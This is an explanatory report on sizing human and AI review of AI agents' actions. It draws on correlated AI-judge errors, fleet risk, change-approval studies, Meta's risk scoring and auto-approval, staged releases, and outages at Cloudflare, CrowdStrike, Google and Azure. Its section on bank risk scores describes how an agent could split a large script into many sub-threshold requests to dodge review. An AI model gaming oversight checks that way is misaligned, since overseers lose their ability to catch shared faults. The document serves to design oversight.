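*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that using models from different families did not eliminate the errors that AI judges share, nor did changing the prompt style or training seed. Its ten judges, which compared pairs of AI answers, were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Approving an agent's actions is a different task, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, a company that asks ten AI reviewers about a million-record script should not treat their agreement as ten separate opinions. A reviewer who works from different evidence, such as the postal directory, would probably add more than an eleventh AI reviewer.

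### Many agents built on one model

So far the shared error has come from one approval, but it can also come from many approvals that look unrelated. Nagaraj and Lee, of the Federal Reserve Board and the Cleveland Fed, calculate expected harm as probability times severity times blast radius, much like Nph above. They adapted the formula from banks, which multiply the probability of default by the share of the loan lost and the amount owed. They then ask what happens when an institution runs many agents on the same underlying model.

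The risk measure here is *expected shortfall*, the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes. Suppose a fault in the shared model appears with probability s, where s is at most 1%, and costs M per agent when it does. As the fleet grows, the agents' separate mistakes average out, but the shared fault still adds M·s/0.01 per agent to the expected shortfall. For example, a 0.5% chance of a fault that costs $1,000 per agent has an expected cost of $5 per agent, but it adds $500 per agent to the expected shortfall, whether there are a hundred agents or a million.

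In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative simulation, a single agent needs protection against a tail loss of $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 per agent. If the 256 agents share a model, it falls only to $782.

The fan-out of each approval can therefore understate what is at stake. If 10,000 clerks each approve one correction from their own copy of the same agent, every approval has a fan-out of one, and the formula doesn't justify even a minute of review for any of them. But if the agent misreads a certain kind of address, all 10,000 corrections may be wrong together. It makes more sense to spend the 3.8 hours reviewing the agent before the company gives it to the clerks. The time spent on that review is spread over every later request, much as the time spent checking one script is spread over every record it changes.

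### Does review work against irreversible harm?

A bank also holds capital, a reserve that absorbs losses larger than it expected. Nagaraj and Lee argue that irreversible harm has no equivalent, because no reserve can recall leaked data. They also prove a theorem that would show review to be insufficient if it applied to prior approval. They conclude that no amount of review or backup is enough for irreversible harm, and that only prevention works, which means making the harmful action impossible for the agent.

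In one example, a customer-service agent very occasionally sends a large, irreversible payment, typically about $80,000. The company wants the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500. Without prevention, that average never falls below about $148,000, however much the company spends on review and on making other actions reversible.

In their proof, Nagaraj and Lee split the loss into a recoverable part, which shrinks as review and reversibility increase, and an irreversible part, which they multiply by (1 − prevention). Because review does not appear in the irreversible part, increasing it without limit removes the recoverable losses but leaves the irreversible ones unchanged. The theorem follows only because the proof assumes its conclusion, that review cannot reduce irreversible losses.

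The assumption is reasonable for monitoring that notices a payment after it has left, but not for prior approval, which is meant to stop the payment before it leaves. Nagaraj and Lee concede this in their list of limitations. If review blocks a share q of the irreversible actions, the minimum loss falls to (1 − q) times its former value, and review can partly replace prevention. On their numbers, reviewers would have to stop at least 98.3% of the bad payments to meet the $2,500 limit. If each hour of review halved the chance of missing a bad payment, about six hours per payment would be enough. That is slow and expensive, but possible for payments of this size if the agent doesn't request many of them.

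The result changes again if reviewers share a blind spot. If 10% of bad payments look correct to every reviewer, q can never exceed 90%, and the company misses its limit no matter how many hours of review it pays for. On these numbers, any blind spot larger than 1.7% makes the limit impossible to meet, so Nagaraj and Lee's conclusion can still hold in practice even though their proof does not cover prior approval.

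The paper's simulation is closer to real approval than the theorem is, because it lets reviewers block the irreversible payment. A reviewer who examines a harmful action stops it 90% of the time, and coverage drops when many requests arrive together. The simulation leaves out that people's attention may also fade as requests pile up. With review alone, an irreversible payment has about a 0.066% chance of getting through per session, which comes to about 660 such payments a year at a million sessions a year.

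Nagaraj and Lee also define prevention broadly, so that it includes sending an irreversible action through a separately authorised path outside the agent's control. If a person gives that authorisation, it is a form of prior approval. They rule out relying on checks that come too late. PocketOS would have had such an approval gate if the right to delete production data had been reserved for a person. The protection it gave would then have depended on q, the share of bad requests the person refused.

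## Do heavier approvals prevent failed changes?

The arithmetic in favour of longer review is based on the assumption that each hour of checking catches a share of the remaining flaws. People who run large computer systems have argued for decades about whether extra approvals do this in practice. Most of their evidence concerns software that people wrote and released, so it applies to AI agents only to the extent that their changes fail in similar ways.

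### How organisations approve changes

Many companies follow ITIL, a set of practices for running IT services that sorts changes into three classes. A *standard change* is a routine, low-risk change that the company has authorised in advance, such as replacing a failed disk. A *normal change* needs its own assessment and approval, from someone more senior if the risk is greater. An *emergency change*, such as a fix during an outage, goes through a faster version of the same process, and staff may finish the paperwork afterwards. In many companies, a *change advisory board*, a group of managers and specialists who meet regularly, examines the larger normal changes.

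For a standard change, the company assesses the procedure fully when someone writes or alters it, then lets staff repeat it without a new assessment. Review therefore depends on how risky and how familiar the procedure is. If the company also wants review to depend on how often staff will run the procedure, it has to add that rule itself.

US federal agencies follow SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST. Control CM-4 requires an agency to analyse how a change to any system could affect security and privacy before making it. For systems whose failure would do at least moderate harm, control CM-3 also requires the agency to decide which types of change need formal control, approve or reject each such change in light of that analysis, and keep records. For systems whose failure would do the most harm, the agency must also test the change in a separate environment. Like Amazon's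 list of Tier-1 systems, these rules scale review mainly with the importance of the system. An agency could take account of an individual change's reach in the impact analysis.

*Separation of duties* means that nobody can be the only approver of a change they wrote. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026) explains that EU law requires this of financial firms, along with clear governance and thorough records. One other approver is enough to satisfy the rule, whether the change reaches one server or ten thousand.

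### What advisory boards let through

In 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms had made to live systems in 2019. The average firm made about 35,000 (King, *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes. Advisory boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they examined. At some firms the board rejected none, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021).

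The FCA suspected that the boards were acting more as "flight control" than as a check on quality, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. On this view, a board mainly stops changes from conflicting with one another. But a high approval rate is weak evidence that boards miss faults. If 5% of major changes would cause an incident, a board that could spot every one of them would still approve 95%. To judge the boards, we would need to know how many of the rejected changes would have failed, and how many other changes people improved because they expected questions from the board.

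The higher failure rate of major changes doesn't show that boards do harm either, because boards review the hardest changes. People at the regulator's workshops blamed the changes' complexity and the difficulty of splitting them up. Some evidence does favour formal oversight. Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms with longer-standing governance arrangements had more successful changes, and the FCA credits strong governance and risk management in its own summary. But governance covers much more than approvals, and firms with long-standing arrangements may also have more experienced staff.

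### The DORA survey

The best-known evidence against heavy approval is in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019). DORA, a software delivery research programme that now belongs to Google, surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near software development that year. It sorted them into four groups by how often their teams released software, how long a change took to reach users, how long they took to recover from a failure, and what share of their changes failed. The typical low performer released software between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of its changes failed.

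Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required a senior manager or an outside body, such as an advisory board, to approve significant changes. Only 12% of all respondents were low performers, so the absolute difference is smaller than that ratio may suggest. If half of the respondents had faced such a process, about 17% of that half would have been low performers, compared with 7% of the rest.

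The figure of 2.6 also combines speed with safety, so an approval process that slowed releases without affecting failures would still push a team towards the bottom group. DORA therefore looked at failure rates separately and found no evidence that formal approval lowered them. The programme's founders had reached the same conclusion in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they report that external approval was associated with slower delivery and recovery but had "no correlation with change fail rate". They call it worse than having no approval process at all.

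### How slow approval could make changes riskier

DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up their work and release it in larger batches, which are more likely to fail, and it says its survey data supported this. *Automated Change Management* (Paul, 2022) describes a similar pattern at the bank Morgan Stanley. One engineer there listed everything needed to get a single line of code into use, and the paperwork took 81 steps and four hours of effort over two days. A change could need seven or eight approvers. Teams responded by bundling their changes, often into weekend releases.

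A formula from stock control gives a rough idea of how strong this effect is. Suppose a team finishes λ changes a week, each approval takes F hours of work whatever the size of the release, and every week that a finished change waits costs the equivalent of w hours. The total cost per change is lowest when the number of changes in each release is

B* = √(2λF / w)

With five changes a week, four hours per approval and one hour lost for each week a change waits, the team should release about six changes at a time. If approval takes sixteen hours, it should release about thirteen, so quadrupling the approval work doubles the batch size.

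Larger batches fail more often partly because they contain more changes that could be faulty, just as longer plans have more steps that could go wrong. If each of twenty changes has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a release of all twenty has a 33% chance of failing, although the expected number of faults is no higher than in twenty separate releases. The real drawbacks of bundling are that engineers must work out which change caused the failure, that undoing the release also removes the nineteen good changes, and that changes may interfere with one another.

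DORA's batches combine different changes, whereas the script that corrects a million addresses repeats the same change. Slow approval could still increase the number of corrections the script makes per approval, because an agent that has to wait a week for a clerk may collect that week's corrections into one request. A fixed delay per request encourages this bundling, but a review that takes longer for larger requests encourages it much less, because bundling then saves less time.

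Slow approval also delays repairs. At Morgan Stanley, the manager of a compliance system found a bug one evening, and a fix was live 45 minutes later under a newer, automated process. Changes to that system had previously taken two weeks. If the company with the misspelled streets needs two weeks of approvals to reverse a bad correction, it will keep sending out misaddressed parcels during that time.

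### What the survey can't show

Organisations often add approvals because their changes have been failing. Paul says that Morgan Stanley added approvers after individual incidents and never removed them. Amazon introduced its two-reviewer rule after its outages. A survey at one point in time would show such organisations with heavy approvals and poor results even if the approvals were helping. DORA's analysis accounted for industry, company size and respondents' experience, but the age of the systems and how serious a failure would be could also affect both approvals and results.

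DORA recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it probably reached mostly teams that already favoured fast, frequent releases. The link between approvals and overall performance was also statistically weaker than most others in DORA's model.

The most serious problem may be how DORA measured failure. Respondents chose a range for the share of their changes that failed, and the lowest range was 0–15%. The financial firms' rates of 1.6% for all changes and 3.8% for major ones are well within that range. If an advisory board had cut a bank's failure rate on major changes from 7.6% to 3.8%, the bank would have given the same answer. The survey is reasonable evidence that formal approval doesn't bring down very high failure rates, but it can hardly detect an effect in either direction at organisations where few changes fail.

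### Evidence against a form of review

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends flagging high-risk changes early so that they get additional scrutiny. It lists "treating all changes equally" as a common mistake, because it keeps people from concentrating on the changes that need attention. For ordinary changes, it recommends review by a colleague on the same team, backed by automated tests. Advisory boards would instead help teams coordinate and would give input on major business decisions, since people far from a change may not understand its effects. The 2019 report also suggests automatic limits that approval can't override, such as blocking any change that raises computing costs above a set amount.

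DORA's survey asked about approval of *significant* changes, so a critic of proportionate review could argue that the process it found ineffective was already proportionate. This is a fair point against sending large changes to a distant committee, which is the most common way of scaling review. But DORA didn't compare teams that gave risky changes more expert attention with teams that didn't, so its finding is little evidence of whether that works.

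### Letting a risk score decide

Meta has tried to direct attention with a statistical model called the Diff Risk Score, which estimates how likely a code change (a "diff" at Meta) is to cause a severe incident for users. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions. The simpler one is a regression that uses facts such as the number of files changed, the author's experience, earlier incidents in the same files, and whether the code belongs to a critical service. The newer one is a language model, trained on past changes with known outcomes, that reads the change itself.

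Meta uses the score to decide which changes to hold back at sensitive times. It holds the riskiest 5% on weekends, when fewer engineers are available, and up to 50% when an incident would affect many users, such as around Black Friday. Anyone whose change is held can make it safer, wait, or ask a manager for an exception. Abreu and colleagues tested both versions on 181,052 past changes, of which 305 had caused an incident.

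| Share of changes held | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the language model | Changes held per incident caught (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Holding changes at random would catch one incident for every 594 changes held, so holding the riskiest 5% by score catches about five times as many incidents per change. But expanding the hold from the riskiest 10% to the riskiest 50% catches only one more incident for about every 514 extra changes held, which is only slightly better than chance. These figures count an incident as caught if the system held the change, but a reviewer would still have to find the fault.

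The score estimates the chance of an incident (p in the earlier formula for review time), but not how many people it would affect. A company that reviewed only the changes most likely to fail could therefore miss one that is unlikely to fail but would be disastrous if it did. Changes to settings, like the new refund limit, are a particular concern because they can affect many people. Meta (2025) says they are another large source of incidents and that its models for them are at an earlier stage. Scoring an agent's other actions, such as deletions and payments, would be harder still for most companies. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on records that included 1,981 incidents with carefully traced causes, and few companies have similar records.

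Meta has also run a randomised trial of extra review, which avoids the main weakness of DORA's survey. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and assigned about half an additional, recommended reviewer. Engineers who tried to release such a change without resolving the warning also saw a prompt, which they could bypass by giving a reason. They could clear the warning without the reviewer's approval by adding a plan to undo the change safely, so Meta accepted reversibility as a partial substitute for review.

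In the group with the extra reviewer, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and 9.6% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold. Reviewers wrote 6% more comments. The time from first publication to release rose by only 0.45%. This is the best evidence here that extra review aimed at risky changes alters what people release, with little delay. Paraspatki and colleagues did not report incidents, so the trial doesn't establish that the extra reviewer prevented any. If the changes failed as often as the riskiest 5% in the earlier test, each half of the trial would have contained about 70 incidents, enough to reveal a reduction of about 40%. The trial also can't separate the reviewer's effect from the prompt's.

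Engineers complained that the recommended reviewer often didn't know the code well. In a later trial on 5,372 changes, Meta chose reviewers based on their recent work on the same files and with the same author. These reviewers commented 10% more than those chosen by the old method. The choice of reviewer seems to matter as well as the number of reviewers.

### Automatic approval at a bank

Morgan Stanley used a score to remove approvals from low-risk changes. The score rises with the size of the change, the time it takes to carry out, any manual steps, the number of past incidents on the system, and the system's importance. Good evidence of testing lowers it. Software approves changes that score below a threshold, provided a colleague has reviewed the code. Other changes go to human approvers, who then have fewer to consider. Paul says the team checked its rules against the bank's records,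 which grow by more than 200,000 changes every two years.

In a six-month pilot, the bank made 1,500 changes to 58 systems this way, and none caused an incident. The pilot included only changes that the score rated as low-risk, so it can't be fairly compared with the bank's average incident rate of about 1.5%, which would have meant 22 or 23 incidents. The pilot's record is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.2%, and low-risk changes may have failed that rarely under the old process. The pilot does suggest that the old approvals, which took three and a half days on average, added little for these changes.

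A senior colleague objected that staff could game the score to get below the threshold. Paul replied that this was the point, because the ways of lowering the score also make a change safer. That is true of splitting a release of twenty different changes into twenty small ones, but not of splitting up the address script's work. An agent could divide a million corrections into a thousand requests of a thousand records each, all below the threshold, and a flaw in the script would still spoil every record unless someone checked the early results. A company that scores requests by size therefore has to add together the sizes of requests that run the same script.

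### When AI writes the changes

AI tools have made the shortage of reviewers worse. In the summer 2025 survey behind DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 95% of respondents used AI at work and 30% had little or no trust in the code it produced. Teams that used more AI delivered more software but had less stable releases. Google Cloud attributes the instability to a larger volume of changes passing through weak testing and slow feedback. This is again a correlation, and the tools have improved a lot since then, but the volume has kept growing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and that AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

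Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without human review. A change must pass fixed rules, score low enough on the Diff Risk Score, and pass a code review by an AI. By default, a change from an AI tool qualifies only if it is among the safest 20%. This threshold can rise to the safest 50% if the tool has had a good record over the previous 60 days. Meta also caps the number of changes that each set of AI instructions can release per day. The caps range from 10 to 2,000 and limit the damage if the AI reviewer makes the same mistake as the author.

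RADAR had released more than 331,000 changes by the time of the study. They caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. Much of this gap comes from selection. In the earlier test, the safer half of changes contained 11.5% of the incidents, so those changes failed about an eighth as often as the riskier half even without any difference in review. Adams and colleagues also report that experts who examined the incidents judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. That supports dropping human review for these changes, though the judgement came from within Meta and after the fact.

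RADAR treats bulk edits differently depending on how they could fail. If a program makes the same fully specified edit throughout Meta's code, people review the program once, and RADAR accepts every change it produces without examining each one. If a language model writes each edit, the results can differ, so RADAR scores and reviews every change separately. This matches the earlier distinction between shared and independent errors. But Meta sets no daily limit on the programs it approves as a whole, so the safety of those edits depends heavily on that one review.

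## Can a staged release do part of the reviewer's work?

A reviewer who approves a program that will make a million edits has to predict what the program will do. A staged release lets the operator see the results on a few targets first. This can expose flaws the reviewer missed, including some that nobody could have found by reading the program, but only if the flaws show up early and someone is measuring what they affect.

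### The steps of a staged release

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which every change to live code or settings must pass automatic health checks. Engineers can first try a change on test servers that receive copies of real traffic, where a fault harms no users. The change then goes to a small number of live machines, called a *canary*. Software compares these machines with a control group still running the old version, checking crashes, error rates, memory use and anything else the service's owners have chosen. The control group matters because traffic rises and falls during the day, so errors might exceed a fixed limit every evening even when nothing is wrong.

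The change stays on the first group for a waiting period, called the *bake time*, because some faults take a while to appear. If a check fails, the system usually restores the old version on the affected machines, though some services pause the release and call an engineer instead. If the checks pass, the change moves to a larger group and the steps repeat.

In the misspelled streets example, the first group might be 10,000 records, and the health measurement would be the share of parcels returned. The control group would be customers whose addresses the script has not yet processed, and reversal would mean restoring the old spellings. An agent could carry out all of this, but the decision to move to the next group should depend on the returned parcels, not on the agent's own report.

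Engineers also divide systems into *cells*, separate copies that each serve some of the users. Staging limits how many machines run a faulty change, while cells limit how many users are affected when one of those machines fails. In Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications, thousands of customers share servers, so a bad setting for one customer can crash a server that many others depend on. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, describe a plan to split the service into very small cells by June 2026, so that one customer's configuration can't harm other customers.

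### How far a faulty change gets

Suppose a change goes to 1% of its targets, then to 10%, then to all of them. If it is faulty, each of the first two stages has a 90% chance of revealing the fault. The release then stops at 1% nine times out of ten, stops at 10% nine times out of a hundred, and reaches everybody once in a hundred:

average reach = 0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 100% = 2.8%

A faulty script for a million addresses would therefore spoil 28,000 on average. Using 28,000 instead of a million in the formula for review hours lowers the best review time before release from 10.4 hours to 5.3. On these assumptions, staging replaces about five hours of review.

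The company can do better by fixing the size of the first group instead of its share of the batch. Suppose it starts with 1,000 records and multiplies by ten at each stage. Every stage before the last again has a 90% chance of catching a fault. A faulty script then spoils 3,700 records on average in a batch of a million and 4,600 in a batch of ten million. The larger batch justifies only about 19 more minutes of review, compared with 3.3 more hours if the company releases everything at once. This seriously challenges the claim that review before release should grow with fan-out.

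The challenge depends on each stage having an independent chance of catching the fault. If both early stages in the first example use the same measurements, and 10% of faults don't affect those measurements, the second stage adds nothing and the average reach is 10.9%. In the second example, if 1% of faults are invisible at every stage, the average rises to about 13,700 records for a batch of a million and 104,600 for a batch of ten million, so it again grows almost in proportion to the batch. A reviewer who knows a change will go out in stages should therefore spend most of the review on faults that the early stages wouldn't show.

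### Rare faults and background noise

The early stages of a release miss some faults because those faults affect too few targets. If a fault affects a share f of targets, n early exposures include at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, as in a random sample of records.

| The fault strikes | Chance that 10,000 exposures include a case | Chance that 100,000 exposures include a case | Expected cases in a million |
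|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 99.995% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 1 |

A first group of 10,000 targets will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one target in a thousand, but will usually miss one that affects one in 100,000. The harm from a missed fault varies: ten misdirected parcels are a nuisance, but ten cars whose brakes fail after a software update are a disaster. The operator has to rely on review and testing to catch rare, severe faults before anyone is exposed.

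The table also holds only if a single case is enough to raise the alarm, which is seldom true. Suppose one parcel in a thousand comes back anyway. Among 10,000 parcels, the company expects ten returns, give or take about three. It would notice a script that caused ten more returns, but not one that caused a single extra return. To detect a rise from 1 to 1.1 returns per 1,000 parcels at three standard deviations, the company would need about 900,000 parcels, and by then the release would be nearly complete.

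More sensitive alarms would catch smaller effects but would also raise more false alarms. KL and colleagues found that engineers stopped investigating checks that often raised false alarms, and some tried to have them deleted. This is much the same problem as approval fatigue, but it affects the engineer on call instead of the approver. Meta responded by letting engineers replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data, including known incidents, before using it. It also improved the default checks, which most teams never change. Over a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures by hand and found that the automatic count was only slightly too low. KL and colleagues give no matching figure for missed faults, so some of the improvement could have come from looser checks.

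Checking more often also creates false alarms. An engineer who runs an ordinary statistical test every minute, and stops the release at the first positive result, will eventually stop a good change. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) presents tests developed at Netflix that keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, even if the engineer monitors the canary continuously. The engineer can therefore stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

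### The Cloudflare outages

Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks and speeding up pages. On 18 November 2025, most of its core traffic stopped. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in permissions on one of its databases. A program queried that database every five minutes to build a file of "features", the traits a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. The query didn't specify which set of tables to read, so when the new permissions made a second set visible, it returned duplicates and the file more than doubled in size.

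The software that handles traffic could load at most 200 features, well above the about 60 that the model used. The new file exceeded the limit, so the software crashed and visitors saw error pages. An older version of the software didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people.

Cloudflare's engineers had staged the permission change, updating the database cluster one part at a time. But the harm came through the file, and each new file went to every machine in the network. Staging also made the fault harder to diagnose. The program produced a bad file only when its query ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept failing and recovering, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also failed, by coincidence, and this too looked like an attack. The first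 errors reached customers at 11:28 UTC. Engineers stopped the bad files at 14:24, traffic was largely normal by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

A reviewer could have prevented this only by knowing that a bot-detection program elsewhere in the company contained a careless query. Nobody could have reviewed the files either, since the program built 288 of them a day. A short trial of each file on a few machines would have been much more likely to work. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after the first errors, so a five-minute trial would probably have been long enough.

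On 5 December a different change broke websites that accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers had to let the firewall examine larger requests to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. They released that change gradually, and during the release they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they switched it off through a separate configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

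Switching off the tool triggered a bug that had been in the older version of the traffic software for years. The outage reached its full extent within a minute, automatic alerts followed two minutes later, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes in total. The engineers had followed a standard procedure, and a reviewer would have seen a request to disable an internal tool that had no effect on customer traffic. Almost any risk-tier scheme would have put that request in the lowest tier. If the change had gone to 1% of servers for five minutes, the bug would have affected roughly 0.3% of traffic, and the alerts would probably have stopped the rollout there.

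Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks later, explains why the company released software in stages but not configuration changes. New software went first to employees, then to free users, then to growing shares of other customers, and the system could automatically reverse a bad release. Configuration changes went through the system that carries customers' settings, which reaches 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that its staff could often use this speed but rarely needed it.

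Cloudflare finished the work in spring 2026. Its new system, Snapstone, packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with health monitoring and automatic reversal. Most internal configuration changes now go through it. Cloudflare expects that the faulty file from November would now reach only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible because the November and December faults were both obvious within minutes. But even a year without an outage as large as November's would be weak evidence for it, because Cloudflare had gone six years without one before then.

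Staging also wouldn't be the only reason for any improvement. Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last file it could read, and if there is none, it generally lets traffic through without the bot check. That would have prevented most of the harm in November even if the bad file had reached every machine. The company has also added AI reviewers that check all code against written rules, and any apparent violation gets additional human review. Cloudflare says these rules would have blocked the code behind both outages.

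### Stages that were missing at CrowdStrike and Google

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, 8.5 million of them according to KL and colleagues. CrowdStrike already released its software for customers' computers in stages, starting with its own staff and then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the frequent data files it sent out describing new kinds of attack, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

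The faulty file required the software to examine a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists the checks that missed the mismatch, including the software's release tests, a stress test, and the successful use of several earlier files. In all of these, the 21st field accepted any value, so the software never had to examine it. An automatic validator then passed the new file because it relied on a definition that wrongly specified 21 inputs, and more checks of the same kind would have passed it too.

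Releasing the file to a small group first would have revealed the problem at once, because the computers crashed. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each, and now lets customers decide when and where to accept them.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 shows that a change can pass through every stage of a release without its new code ever running. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes a program that checks whether each incoming request is within the customer's limits. On 29 May, Google added a feature to this program and released it region by region. The new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release, so no fault appeared. In the formula for rare faults, f was zero throughout, so no number of exposures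 would have revealed the fault.

Two weeks later, someone added a policy with blank fields. The policy data spread worldwide within seconds, the new code ran for the first time, and the program crashed repeatedly in every region. Google had a separate copy of the program in each region, but separate copies can't help when they all receive the same bad data at once. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, although the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

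Google identifies two missing stages. A *feature flag*, a switch that turns on new code after it has been installed, would have let engineers activate the feature for internal projects first and then region by region. The policy data should also have spread gradually. For an agent that edits rules, this means a trial has to include cases the edit affects. If a shop raises its automatic refund limit from $20 to $200 in one branch for a day, and no customer there asks for more than $20 back, the trial hasn't tested the new limit.

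### How well automatic checks catch bad releases

The most detailed measurements come from Gandalf, a system that Microsoft used to decide whether releases in its Azure cloud could continue (Li, Cheng and colleagues, *Gandalf*, 2020). The hardest part was working out which change had caused a fault, because Azure had more than 300 releases a day and machines also failed for unrelated reasons. When a fault occurred, Gandalf counted it against every component recently updated on that machine, giving more weight to the latest updates. It discounted faults that had also appeared before the update, then checked whether the faults were concentrated on machines that had received the update. Finally, it estimated whether enough machines and customers were affected to stop the release.

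Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in changes to the software on the machines that run customers' programs. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that were real, was 92.4%. Li and colleagues report that its *recall*, the share of real faults that raised an alarm, was 100%. By this they mean that no bad release caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults could have got through without lowering the figure.

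Gandalf monitored more than 1,200 regional releases of the services that manage the cloud. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report a precision of 94.9%, which matches these counts. They also report a recall of 99.8%, but the usual formula gives 37 out of 39, or 94.9%. Their recall figure is close to the share of all releases in which Gandalf missed no faults, and most of those releases had none.

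These results make the 90% catch rate in the earlier arithmetic look reasonable for faults that cause crashes or errors. Gandalf stopped 99.2% of suspicious releases before they reached the main production regions. It also cut release times by more than half, largely because teams no longer had to exchange emails to clear suspicious alarms and obtain approval. In this case, staging with good measurements replaced some human approval. This would be harder for an agent's refunds or emails, since a wrong refund doesn't produce an error message.

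People could still override the system. When Gandalf stopped one release in the canary regions, the team responsible said, based on experience, that the faults were unrelated to its change, and the release manager asked to go ahead. Gandalf stopped the release again at the next stage, and the team then found that its change was at fault.

Other changes have escaped the stages altogether. Like Amazon's approval process, stages help only if nobody can skip them. On 9 October 2025, engineers doing a manual clean-up bypassed Azure Front Door safeguards that had already blocked a bad configuration. By our reading of Microsoft's availability figures, this disrupted service at about 6% of capacity in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes paused updates that resumed on many network gateways at once instead of in stages.

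### Harm that comes late

Staging a release protects nobody if the harm appears only after the last stage. This is roughly what happened at Azure Front Door on 29 October 2025. A bad configuration passed every stage and health check because the servers reported success before they cleaned up the old configuration. A bug in the clean-up then crashed them worldwide. The release had also replaced the "last known good" copy that engineers would have used to reverse it. Servers had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations from scratch, which took about four and a half hours.

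Microsoft lengthened the release from five to ten minutes to about 45 minutes. It also made servers finish all the processing before they report success, so that a fault of this kind appears within ten seconds. The second change is probably more valuable, because a longer wait catches only faults that appear during the wait. At the time of the Gandalf study, most catastrophic faults in Azure appeared within an hour, but one faulty network update crashed machines 24 to 72 hours after they received it. Gandalf caught that fault because it kept monitoring for 30 days.

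Many effects of an agent's actions appear much later than that. If returned parcels take a week to arrive, the company with the misspelled streets has to wait at least a week after each stage. If fraudsters take three months to notice a higher refund limit, a one-week trial in a single branch will look like a success.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Reversing a release doesn't always reverse its effects. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but the computers that had crashed stayed broken until someone repaired them, and it took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99% of its sensors to be back online. A staged release would have broken fewer computers, but it wouldn't have helped the owners of those in the first group. If an agent is about to delete the photographs of a million customers, a 1% trial still destroys the photographs of 10,000 of them.

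A staged release can't help with an action that has a single target, because there is no first 1% to test it on. One large payment, or one command that deletes the only copy of a research archive, takes effect all at once, so preventing a mistake depends entirely on review or on limits to what the agent can do.

Sometimes the operator can start with a group where a failure would harm nobody. Meta's test servers receive copies of real traffic, but their answers go to nobody. Microsoft designed a similar safeguard, Food Taster, for Azure Front Door. It runs as a separate process on every server, serves no customers, and loads each new configuration first. If a configuration crashes Food Taster, the processes that serve customers never load that configuration. The company with the misspelled streets could run its script on a copy of the database, although this would not show whether the parcels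 arrive.

### Changes that can't wait or can't be divided

Even changes that seem to need to take effect everywhere at once can sometimes be staged. Google's limits on how much each customer may use are global, and if the limits differed between regions for an hour, a customer might exceed the limit in one region and be within it in another. After its outage, Google decided to spread such data gradually, whatever the business need for speed. It judged an hour of inconsistency to be less harmful than another worldwide crash, and many other operators would probably agree if they compared the two. The choice is harder when old and new versions can't work together, as when two banks have to switch to a new message format at the same moment.

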